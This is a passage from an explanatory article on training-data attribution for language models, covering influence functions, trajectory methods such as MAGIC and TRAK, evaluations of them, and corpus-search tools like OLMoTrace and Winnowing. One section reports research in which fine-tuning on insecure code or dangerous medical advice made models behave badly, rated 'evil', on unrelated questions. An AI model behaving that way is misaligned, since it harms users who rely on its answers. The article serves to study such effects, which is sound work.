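The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. In one query, the prompt was "The first President of the United States was" and the output was "George Washington". The highest-scoring sequences consistently had a phrase like "first President" before the name. When the name came first, the influence fell almost to zero.

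The published examples look somewhat tidier than the raw rankings because Grosse and colleagues usually skipped sequences whose influence was concentrated on only a few tokens. These sequences often seemed irrelevant, but the researchers could not tell whether they were errors of the method or real effects.

For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences (50,000 of 5 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Individual scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. For famous quotations,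 by contrast, all of the top 100 sequences contained near-identical passages.

Paying contributors based on such scores would therefore mean handling a very long list of tiny shares. The scores also covered only pretraining, so they can help estimate where the material for an answer came from, but not why fine-tuning led an assistant to prefer that answer to another.

### Following the training run

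Influence functions use only the finished model. Another group of methods retraces the training run, so it does not require the model to have reached a true minimum of the training loss, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains.

TracIn, from 2020, is the simplest of them. A training step on z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. The query's loss then falls by roughly η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these amounts over a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

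$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{k} \eta_k \, \nabla L(q, \theta_k)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

This needs no Hessian, but it counts each step's effect in full, even when later steps undo it. In the example of the mean, suppose each step uses all five values and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then moves θ a tenth of the way to 4, so only about half a percent of a step's effect remains 50 steps later.

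Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give a formula that accounts for the later steps. If z is in the batch at step s of a run with T steps, leaving it out of that step changes the query's final loss by about

$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

Each factor in the product represents one later training step, and in the example of the mean every factor is 0.9. Over a long run near the minimum, the effects of the value 10 add up to its gradient times 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, and the inverse Hessian was also 1. The influence function is therefore the result of this calculation once training has fully settled.

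The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW, their estimates had a higher rank correlation with the true effect of leaving an example out of one step. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Lower learning rates help because the formula's straight-line approximation is more accurate for smaller steps.

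Calculating curvature at every training step takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It can use EK-FAC to estimate the curvature. SOURCE outperformed other methods most clearly on models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training, as chatbots have.

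*MAGIC* computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each training example's weight, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. It gives every example a weight of 1, then works backwards through every training step. In one test, it predicted the losses of an image classifier after the removal of random 1% subsets of the training data. Its predictions had a 0.96 correlation with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

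The derivative is exact, but the prediction still extrapolates from it in a straight line, so *MAGIC* would also predict −1.2 for the mean of the five numbers. The method depends on smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures need adjusting before they are smooth in this sense.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates that one such derivative takes about as much computation as the training run. The derivative gives a score for every training example, but only for one query, and each further query requires the same amount of computation again. Sindlinger and colleagues left *MAGIC* and SOURCE out of their evaluation because these methods scale poorly to many queries.

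Working backwards also requires the model's earlier states, which take up a lot of disk space. *MAGIC* saves very few of them and recomputes the rest. Quirke and colleagues added an option that stores more states to avoid much of the recomputation. The number of stored states grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100.

### TRAK and Bayesian influence functions

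*TRAK* shortens every gradient by random projection and treats the model as linear in its parameters near their trained values. If a shortened gradient has 4,096 numbers, the matrix to invert has about 17 million entries, which is easily manageable. *TRAK* then computes the scores with the influence formula for a simple linear classifier and averages them over several separately trained models to reduce the noise from the random seed.

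Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid inversion altogether in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*. They replace the single set of trained parameters with many sets drawn from around it, with more draws where the training loss is low. They then measure how the loss on z and the loss on the query vary together across the draws. If the two tend to rise and fall together, z has a positive influence on the query.

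For the five numbers, this means drawing θ from a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of 1/5. The covariance between the losses on 10 and on 7 is 3.62, nearly the same as the influence function's 3.6. Directions without curvature are less of a problem here because the calculation never divides by the curvature. Kreer and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and reported reaching a scale of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, the latter roughly a hundred-thousandth of the OLMo corpus. They list the choice of sampling settings as an unsolved problem.

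### Tools and costs in 2026

Bergson is a free software library from the research group EleutherAI that includes most of these methods. Quirke and colleagues used it to compare four of them on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models as the check:

| Method | What it uses | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
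| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The comparison copies a setup from *MAGIC*, which may favour that method, but the differences are large. Quirke and colleagues advise using whichever method comes closest to *MAGIC* within the available budget. For many queries, they recommend TrackStar or EK-FAC, because a stored index can be reused across queries.

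Model size is no longer the main obstacle for the methods that need less computation. On one machine with eight A100 chips, which are several years old, Bergson could run the plain gradient dot product on a model with 72 billion parameters and EK-FAC on one with 14 billion. dattri-LLM, released in September 2026, ran the dot product, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four newer H200 chips and compressed gradients. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library.

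The amount of training data is a bigger problem. Each of those speed tests covered 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and the OLMo corpus is about 18 million times larger. Liu and colleagues' accuracy tests were also small. On GPT-2, Deng and colleagues' AdamW method achieved a correlation of 0.845 in less time than *MAGIC* took to reach 0.833, but the training data was only 512 sequences of 128 tokens.

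*MAGIC* has worked at a larger scale in fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters and 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text, to find out which tokens the model had learned about biosecurity from. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added parameters. When they retrained the model without the top-scoring 10% of tokens, its loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

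A developer can also collect gradients during training, which Quirke and colleagues estimate adds 17% to the running time. Methods that follow the training run need checkpoints, but the companies behind open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final one, so outsiders can apply these methods only to their own fine-tuning. Influence functions don't need earlier checkpoints, but they do need the final model's parameters and the training examples. For a closed chatbot with a secret corpus, only the developer can run any of these calculations.

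## Tests of whether influence scores find the right training data

The linear datamodeling score only tests predictions about large random subsets of the training data. To test whether the top-ranked documents are the right ones, other studies compare the rankings with particular documents that should be near the top. Those documents differ depending on whether a study tests removal, matching text or factual support.

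### Deleting a property and searching for it

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published the most thorough test so far. It has three steps:

1. Delete every training sentence that has a certain property, such as a point of grammar.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what is left, and check that only the full model has learned the property.
3. Calculate influence scores for the full model and see whether the deleted sentences are at the top of the ranking.

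Retraining the model without a whole group of sentences shows how removing them changes it. The ranking then shows whether influence scores would have predicted the same effect.

The models were small, with 125 or 356 million parameters and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of training text. For grammar, each test item was a pair of similar sentences, one correct and one not, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. There were four patterns:

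- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Quantifiers after "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Question order:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

This table gives the accuracy of the full model, followed by the accuracy after deletion, for three sizes of training corpus:

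| Pattern | 68 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 58% → 62% | 75% → 31% | 75% → 50% |
| Negative polarity | 34% → 18% | 73% → 46% | 86% → 54% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 92% → 69% | 98% → 93% | 98% → 91% |
| Question order | 22% → 13% | 39% → 28% | 59% → 45% |

With the larger corpora, deletion mostly brought accuracy down to about chance or below. The exception was "there", probably because the filter missed some sentences. In a check by hand, it caught 78% of the sentences it should have, and the filter for question order caught only 62%. Oddly, accuracy on reflexives rose at 68 million tokens, where deletion turned 312 wrong answers right and 276 right answers wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed per setting, so some of these changes are presumably noise.

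They ranked training sentences using only the pairs that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. They subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, to cancel out whatever the two have in common. The next table shows how many of the top ten training sentences had the deleted pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Gradient similarity ignores curvature, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it in different ways.

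| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Negative polarity | 35% | 45% | 51% | below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% | below K-FAC |
| Question order | 37% | 15% | 50% | about equal to K-FAC |

BM25's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because that row is in effect a test of matching text. After the subtraction, "himself" and "herself" are the only words left to compare, and the filter for reflexives simply looked for such words. Many of K-FAC's misses were also relevant in a looser way. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it may still help a model learn which pronouns go with "boy".

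Training on more text made only a modest difference to K-FAC's results, except for reflexives, where K-FAC found more of the deleted sentences in the smaller models. This exception is hard to interpret because the smallest models had barely learned reflexives. In practice, queries don't come with an incorrect version of the same sentence. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by influence on the correct sentence alone, the results were similar for "there" and question order but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity.

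### The same test with facts

Facts were harder to remove from a model. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported with at least ten sentences. They then deleted every sentence that named both halves of a learned fact, and sentences that named only one half unless that name was very common. A model retrained without those sentences still learned 398 of the 659 facts.

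For the 261 facts that did disappear, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both halves of the fact. The figure reached 35% for a model trained on a more general corpus, but on only 52 facts. TrackStar did best here, and K-FAC did nearly as well. These figures are far above chance, but the search was easier than a real one because it included all the deleted sentences for a fact and only 5 million of the other sentences.

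In another way, the figures are too harsh. About two thirds of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named only one half of the fact and counted as misses, even though the retraining experiment had also deleted many sentences of this kind. Some of the misses may therefore have helped teach the model the fact. Others look like errors. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

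BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, but only because the test subtracted the incorrect sentence from the correct one. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", so BM25 searched for that word. It improved substantially when given the whole correct sentence.

### Finding documents that state a fact

Chang and colleagues ran a much larger test of factual support, using their 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. They used a second language model to check whether a passage stated a given fact. BM25 ranked such a passage in its top ten for 84.5% of 5,415 facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

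TrackStar's score depends on some seemingly minor details. It scales gradients to the same magnitude because long passages tend to have large gradients, which would otherwise dominate the results. It also gives less weight to features the test questions share, such as their template. A similar gradient method found a supporting passage for 1.5% of the facts with neither step, and for 39.3% with the scaling alone.

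Results also depend on the number of candidates. In a separate search of Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues scored each fact as one divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence, then averaged the scores, so a method that always ranked a supporting sentence first would score 1. Their version of *TRAK* scored 0.401 with about 300 candidates per fact, as in earlier work, and 0.001 with 19.6 million. A good result on a small set of candidates may therefore be a very poor guide to performance on a web-sized corpus.

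The other measure is how much one extra training step on the retrieved passages raises the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. This comparison somewhat favours TrackStar, because a gradient score calculates something close to the effect of one training step. Still, in the Wikipedia search, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90.

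Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether influence scores find documents that contain the answers to factual questions. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions each and used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents for each model. A document containing the answer was among the top 500 for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

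The lower figure doesn't show that larger models rely less on supporting documents. The larger model got more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and each model got half of its questions wrong. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, so if the answer wasn't in the top 500, the document that taught it to the model may not have been in the sample. Some of the documents that contained the answer were in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English keyword search could easily have missed them.

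### A real gap or a faulty method?

These results may mean either that the methods fail to find the documents that caused the answer, or that those documents are not the ones that support it.

The gap between influence and evidence is easiest to accept for calculations, because a worked example can teach a model how to get an answer without containing any evidence for it. Ruis and colleagues also asked their models to calculate the slope of a line through two points. The answer almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents. But for all 20 questions with the larger model, and 16 of 20 with the smaller one, the top 100 included code or a formula for calculating a slope. Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers.

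Something similar can happen with facts. Chang and colleagues asked their model for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. A top-ranked passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess but doesn't state his native language. The retraining experiments also suggest this, since models could still produce many facts after researchers deleted the sentences that named both halves of the fact.

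Influence scores can also miss a document because the model learned from it so well. Chang and colleagues found that, for the most common facts, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. They suggest that the model learned these facts early, so the passages had very small gradients by the end of training. A method that uses only the finished model would then give them low scores.

The October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues gives the best evidence that part of the problem is in the methods. The study used invented facts, so a model could have learned an answer only from the documents that supported it. A method that missed those documents had therefore failed to find either the support for the answer or its source. One kind of fact was a made-up function that always returned the same value, and the test question used a format that appeared in none of the supporting documents.

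With one document per fact, *TRAK* found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. The other gradient methods did poorly throughout. When Yu and colleagues added documents that had the format of the question but described irrelevant functions, *TRAK* found almost nothing. BM25 did well in all these settings, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

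Looking at the scores of individual tokens, they found that the evidence was usually in a few tokens, which the rest of the document drowned out. Part of the cause is the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients have the same direction but different sizes:

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

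If the model predicts a token with 99% probability, the usual gradient is only a hundredth the size of the other gradient. The word that completes a well-learned fact therefore contributes almost nothing, while unpredictable words elsewhere in the document contribute fully. Yu and colleagues also tried averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added, a plain gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, changing the loss instead raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together improved the average result by 35 to 72 percentage points.

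Some of the gap that Chang et al. and Ruis et al. found may therefore come from how they scored documents. How much is unclear, because Yu et al. tested only single-token answers, in models fine-tuned on one narrow task. The best number of tokens also varied between tasks, and with real data nobody has the right answers needed to choose it.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Finding a training document that supports a model's output doesn't show what the model would have produced without training on it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

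Later results support these reasons to different degrees. Better curvature estimates help, since K-FAC beat plain gradient similarity on all four grammar patterns. But the method that went from 1% to 100% in Yu and colleagues' test doesn't use a Hessian, so errors in the inverse Hessian can't have been the main problem there. The point about behaviour is more basic and resembles Worledge and colleagues' example of the moon's diameter, where the loss on an answer changes but its meaning doesn't.

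Several removal tests have given better results than Li and colleagues' verdict suggests. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from an existing set of factual training data and retrained the model. At the largest removal they tried, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK when they changed the loss, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC when they also used only the top tokens. Ruis and colleagues found that removing fine-tuning examples chosen by EK-FAC lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

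Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores could find the examples responsible. They fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half bad examples of this kind, deleted the examples with the highest scores and trained again. In every setting, another model rated the retrained models substantially lower on traits such as "evil".

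Kowal and colleagues argue that scores based on one query tend to favour examples with similar wording. They got the best results by replacing the query with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the trait being traced. This method may suit a developer who wants to fix a general fault, but someone asking about a particular sentence still needs a score for that sentence.

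In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, reported a much less encouraging result. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage or discourage this. They then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data in one of three ways:

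- **Deleting** the chosen examples.
- **Upweighting** them, so that each counted twice.
- **Rewriting** the responses, either to decline or to answer, while keeping the questions.

Deleting and upweighting had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting worked in both directions and had a much larger effect on the chosen examples than on random ones.

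The influence scores found examples related to declining to answer, but didn't reliably predict the effect of deleting them, which is what an influence function is supposed to estimate. A developer who wants to change a model can still use the scores to rank examples. The ranking is much less useful to a writer who wants to know whether the model would have behaved differently without her text, because rewriting an example adds something new to the training data, so its effect doesn't show what removing the example would do.

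These results may differ from Kowal and colleagues' because of the fine-tuning data. Half of the examples Kowal and colleagues used pushed the model towards the behaviour they were measuring. In a more ordinary fine-tuning set, deleting a small share of the examples may change little because many of the others teach much the same thing.

### Methods that disagree

Different methods often produce different rankings, which is another reason for caution. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity measured by a separate text-embedding model, or shared words.

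Rankings from gradient methods had a negligible correlation with those from text-embedding methods. Even within the gradient family, overall rankings computed with the Hessian hardly correlated with those from plain gradients. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list also showed clear agreement only among the text-embedding methods.

Schoenegger and Roth then tried an easier test. They took pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on text embeddings. BM25 often picked up repeated instructions and templates, while the gradient and embedding methods tended to group examples with a similar structure or kind of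 response.

The study doesn't identify which rankings are right, and disagreement alone doesn't show that a method is wrong. BM25 and EK-FAC are meant to measure different things. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about some data's influence, even after other methods had given a negative result.

In a dispute over the lighthouse answer, the publisher of the county history could use BM25, which might well rank the book first because the book names the lighthouse and its keeper. The chatbot's developer could use a gradient method that ranks hundreds of pages about other lighthouses higher, and argue that the book contributed almost nothing. Each side could cite published studies in which its method did better.

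## Searching the training corpus for matching text

A text search can settle whether the training corpus contains the phrase "kept the lamp lit and the door shut", so the publisher and the developer could at least agree on that. The search doesn't require gradients, retraining or even the model. Reading through 4.6 trillion tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index beforehand.

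### How a suffix array works

A suffix array is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the text that follows. Take a corpus of nine words: "the keeper lit the lamp and the keeper slept". Sorting the nine positions alphabetically gives:

| Row | Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the keeper slept |
| 2 | 2 | keeper lit the lamp and… |
| 3 | 8 | keeper slept |
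| 4 | 5 | lamp and the keeper slept |
| 5 | 3 | lit the lamp and… |
| 6 | 9 | slept |
| 7 | 1 | the keeper lit the lamp… |
| 8 | 7 | the keeper slept |
| 9 | 4 | the lamp and the keeper… |

The suffix array is the middle column. All occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows, because texts that begin with the same words sort together. A search for "the keeper" starts in the middle, at row 5. That row begins with "lit the lamp", which comes before "the keeper" in the alphabet, so rows 1 to 5 can't begin with the phrase. Row 7, near the middle of the remaining rows, begins with the phrase. So does row 8, but rows 6 and 9 don't. The phrase therefore occurs twice, at positions 1 and 7.

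Each comparison halves the number of rows left to search. Finding where a phrase belongs takes at most four comparisons in nine rows and about 42 in 4.6 trillion. Doubling the corpus adds one more. The length of the phrase also has little effect on search time. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about 19 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase had 5 tokens or 1,000. A plain table of every five-token phrase in that corpus would take 28 terabytes and couldn't answer queries for longer phrases.

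Infini-gram's index is large, however. It needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the sorted list, which comes to about 32 terabytes for the OLMo corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and made 46 terabytes of web text searchable. The compressed index is slower to search, and counting a string of 1,000 characters took between 8 and 25 seconds in the corpora they timed.

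### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace applies this kind of search to a whole answer, using an infini-gram index of everything the model trained on, including the fine-tuning examples.

OLMoTrace begins by finding every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the corpus and isn't part of a longer match. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' speed test, contains more than 100,000 stretches. OLMoTrace avoids checking them all by running one search per starting token, for the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list, and the longest match from that token is always next to that place.

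If a model trained on the nine words writes "the keeper lit a match", that text would go between "slept" and "the keeper lit the lamp" in the table. It shares no words with "slept" but shares its first three words with "the keeper lit the lamp", so the longest match starting from the first word is "the keeper lit". Starting from the second word gives "keeper lit", which OLMoTrace drops because the longer match contains it. Matches can't run past the end of a sentence or a line.

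Next, OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so a 458-token answer can have at most 23. It estimates how rare a match is by multiplying together the frequencies of its individual tokens in the training data. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give one in a million. The result drops to one in a trillion if each makes up only 0.01%, or if there are six of the 1% tokens, so long phrases count as rarer, as do unusual words. But the calculation doesn't account for words that usually occur together, so a stock phrase can seem much rarer than it is.

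OLMoTrace then fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight to keep the screen tidy. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) points out that a merged highlight might not appear in full in any single document.

Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the full answer as the query. BM25 is the keyword formula also used as a baseline for influence scores. This ranking moves documents about the same subject above those that merely share a phrase. The user sees an 80-token excerpt from each document, can open a 500-token version, and can usually follow a link to the original web page. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

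Liu and colleagues also had a human expert rate the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. A score of 2 means the document is on the right topic but its context is slightly different or it is too specific. In an early version of OLMoTrace, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate documents while they adjusted the settings. GPT-4o's averages for the early version were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28. Its averages for the final version were 1.82 and 1.50.

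In the final version, 63.3% of the first-ranked documents and 55.1% of the top five scored at least 2. More than a third of the first-ranked documents were therefore too general or on another topic. The ratings measure only how well a document matches the topic, so a page could score 3 and still contradict the answer.

### What a match shows

A match proves that the training corpus contains those words. Anyone can check a match by opening the document, whereas influence scores are estimates. It's much harder to show that the model learned the words from that document.

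Short matches often happen by chance. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built a similar tool, SimpleTrace, to measure how often models reproduce training text unprompted. They also searched the training data for the sentences they used as prompts. None appeared in full, but parts of them matched, with an average length of 6.5 to 8 tokens and a maximum of 49. An eight-token match is therefore weak evidence of copying, and the researchers classify a match as long only if it has at least 50 tokens.

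*Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes an example of the problem with stock phrases. When the software developer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, the model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which appeared in a profile of another man. None of the documents it highlighted related to Willison, so they didn't help to explain either error.

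A single answer can contain both useful and useless matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several matches from an answer about the singer Celine Dion and presents matching as a way to identify memorised content. One match, "Her career took off when she won the 1988", leads into her Eurovision Song Contest win. Another, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from a biography of almost any singer.

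Even a long, distinctive match may not identify the source. If forty websites carry the county history and the model quotes a sentence from it, OLMoTrace shows ten of the forty pages at random. The model may have learned the sentence from a page that isn't on the list, or from all forty together. Such duplication is common with long matches. In the training data of OLMo 3, Barmina and colleagues found that the opening of a long match typically occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on how they prompted the model.

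A match also doesn't show how the model produced the text. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI looked up the sum 36 + 59, which Anthropic had traced through a series of internal steps in its own model. They found the sum and its answer, 95, several times in their training data, which suggests that a model could have repeated it from memory. But a model that can add would also write 95. Testing the model on sums that don't occur in the corpus would help to distinguish recall from addition. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the researchers, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

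The argument is stronger when the output is false and the matching documents contain the same error. One OLMo model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cut-off, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the later date in the fine-tuning examples. According to Liu, the developers then removed such dates from the fine-tuning data of a larger model. Asking the larger model for its cut-off date would be an easy way to check this explanation.

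A lack of matches is also hard to interpret. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, traced 26,382 English answers to moral questions from an OLMo model. Only about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the matches, which the researchers take as evidence that the model abstracts from its training data rather than reproducing it. The result makes extensive word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could restate someone's argument in new words without producing a match.

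The same study shows how style can affect the results. About 2.8% of the documents it retrieved came from the fine-tuning data, which contains about 0.05% of the documents in the corpus. Fine-tuning examples may well have taught the model a lot about moral questions, but they are also phrased like chatbot answers, which would produce extra matches regardless of what the model learned from them.

### Paraphrases and renamed code

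Models often make small changes to the text they copy, and changing one word in the middle of a copied sentence splits a long match into two short ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 is often much more likely to produce a nearly exact copy of a training passage than an exact one.

Some newer search tools can also find text that is worded slightly differently from the query. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) combines a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. For the query "olympics gold medal", the tool first lists words similar to "olympics" and discards those that don't occur in the corpus. It then extends the remaining ones with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that don't occur, and does the same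 for "medal". Without this pruning, a five-word phrase with ten alternatives per word would have 100,000 versions to check. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

The tool also allows for added or missing words, and it found test questions in training data that exact search had missed. However, words with similar uses can have different meanings. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62 out of 1 under Yoneda and colleagues' formula. Such a match may show where the wording came from but contain the wrong fact. Because the search follows word order, it would probably still miss a thoroughly rewritten sentence.

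Program code is harder to trace by exact search, since a model can rename the variables in a copied function without changing what the function does. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues tested how well different methods handle such renaming in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (May 2026). They cut fragments from files in an open code dataset, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and searched 100,000 files for the original.

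One of the methods was Winnowing, an older technique for detecting plagiarism. It works in four steps:

1. Remove comments, spaces and other inessential parts of the code.
2. Cut the rest into overlapping strings of five characters and convert each string to a number, called a hash.
3. From every four consecutive hashes, keep the smallest. These are the fingerprints.
4. Compare two files by the share of fingerprints they have in common.

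Four overlapping strings span eight characters, so two files that share any eight consecutive characters also share at least one fingerprint. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints around that name, whereas an exact match breaks off at every renamed variable. Longer fragments contain more of these breaks, and the short pieces between them occur in many unrelated files.

The table gives the average score for fragments of different lengths. The score is again one divided by the rank of the true source, here multiplied by 100.

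| Method | 7 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens | 480 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | 26.1 | 39.2 | 44.3 | 67.3 |
| Winnowing | 20.4 | 68.3 | 84.2 | 97.8 |
| Vector search, then Winnowing | 10.5 | 68.9 | 89.6 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did best only on the shortest fragments, which seldom contain a renamed variable. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the researchers applied the renaming procedure to all of its fragments but to only about half of the others. This can't explain most of the gap, because when Gurioli and colleagues raised the probability of replacing a name from 20% to 60%, Winnowing's average score fell by only 3.5 points.

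Winnowing's search time, however, grows almost in proportion to the number of files. The combined method in the last row of the table avoids this. A small neural network converts each file to a vector, a database finds the 100 files with the most similar vectors, and Winnowing ranks only those.

All of these fragments came from real files, with names replaced by a simple rule. Code that a model writes may differ from its source in messier ways, and real training sets contain billions of files rather than 100,000. Gurioli and colleagues left out code with added, deleted or rewritten statements, because it may draw on many sources and have no single original. When code does have a single original, a match can lead to the author and the terms of use, because the dataset they used records each file's repository, commit dates and any detected licences.

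### Why the search needs the whole corpus

None of these tools can find a document that isn't in the index. If the index covers only part of the training data, the source may be in the rest, so a missing match doesn't show that the text was absent from training. Outsiders can search all of a model's training data only if the developer has published it. Barmina and colleagues note that this rules out most models with downloadable parameters, as well as closed chatbots.

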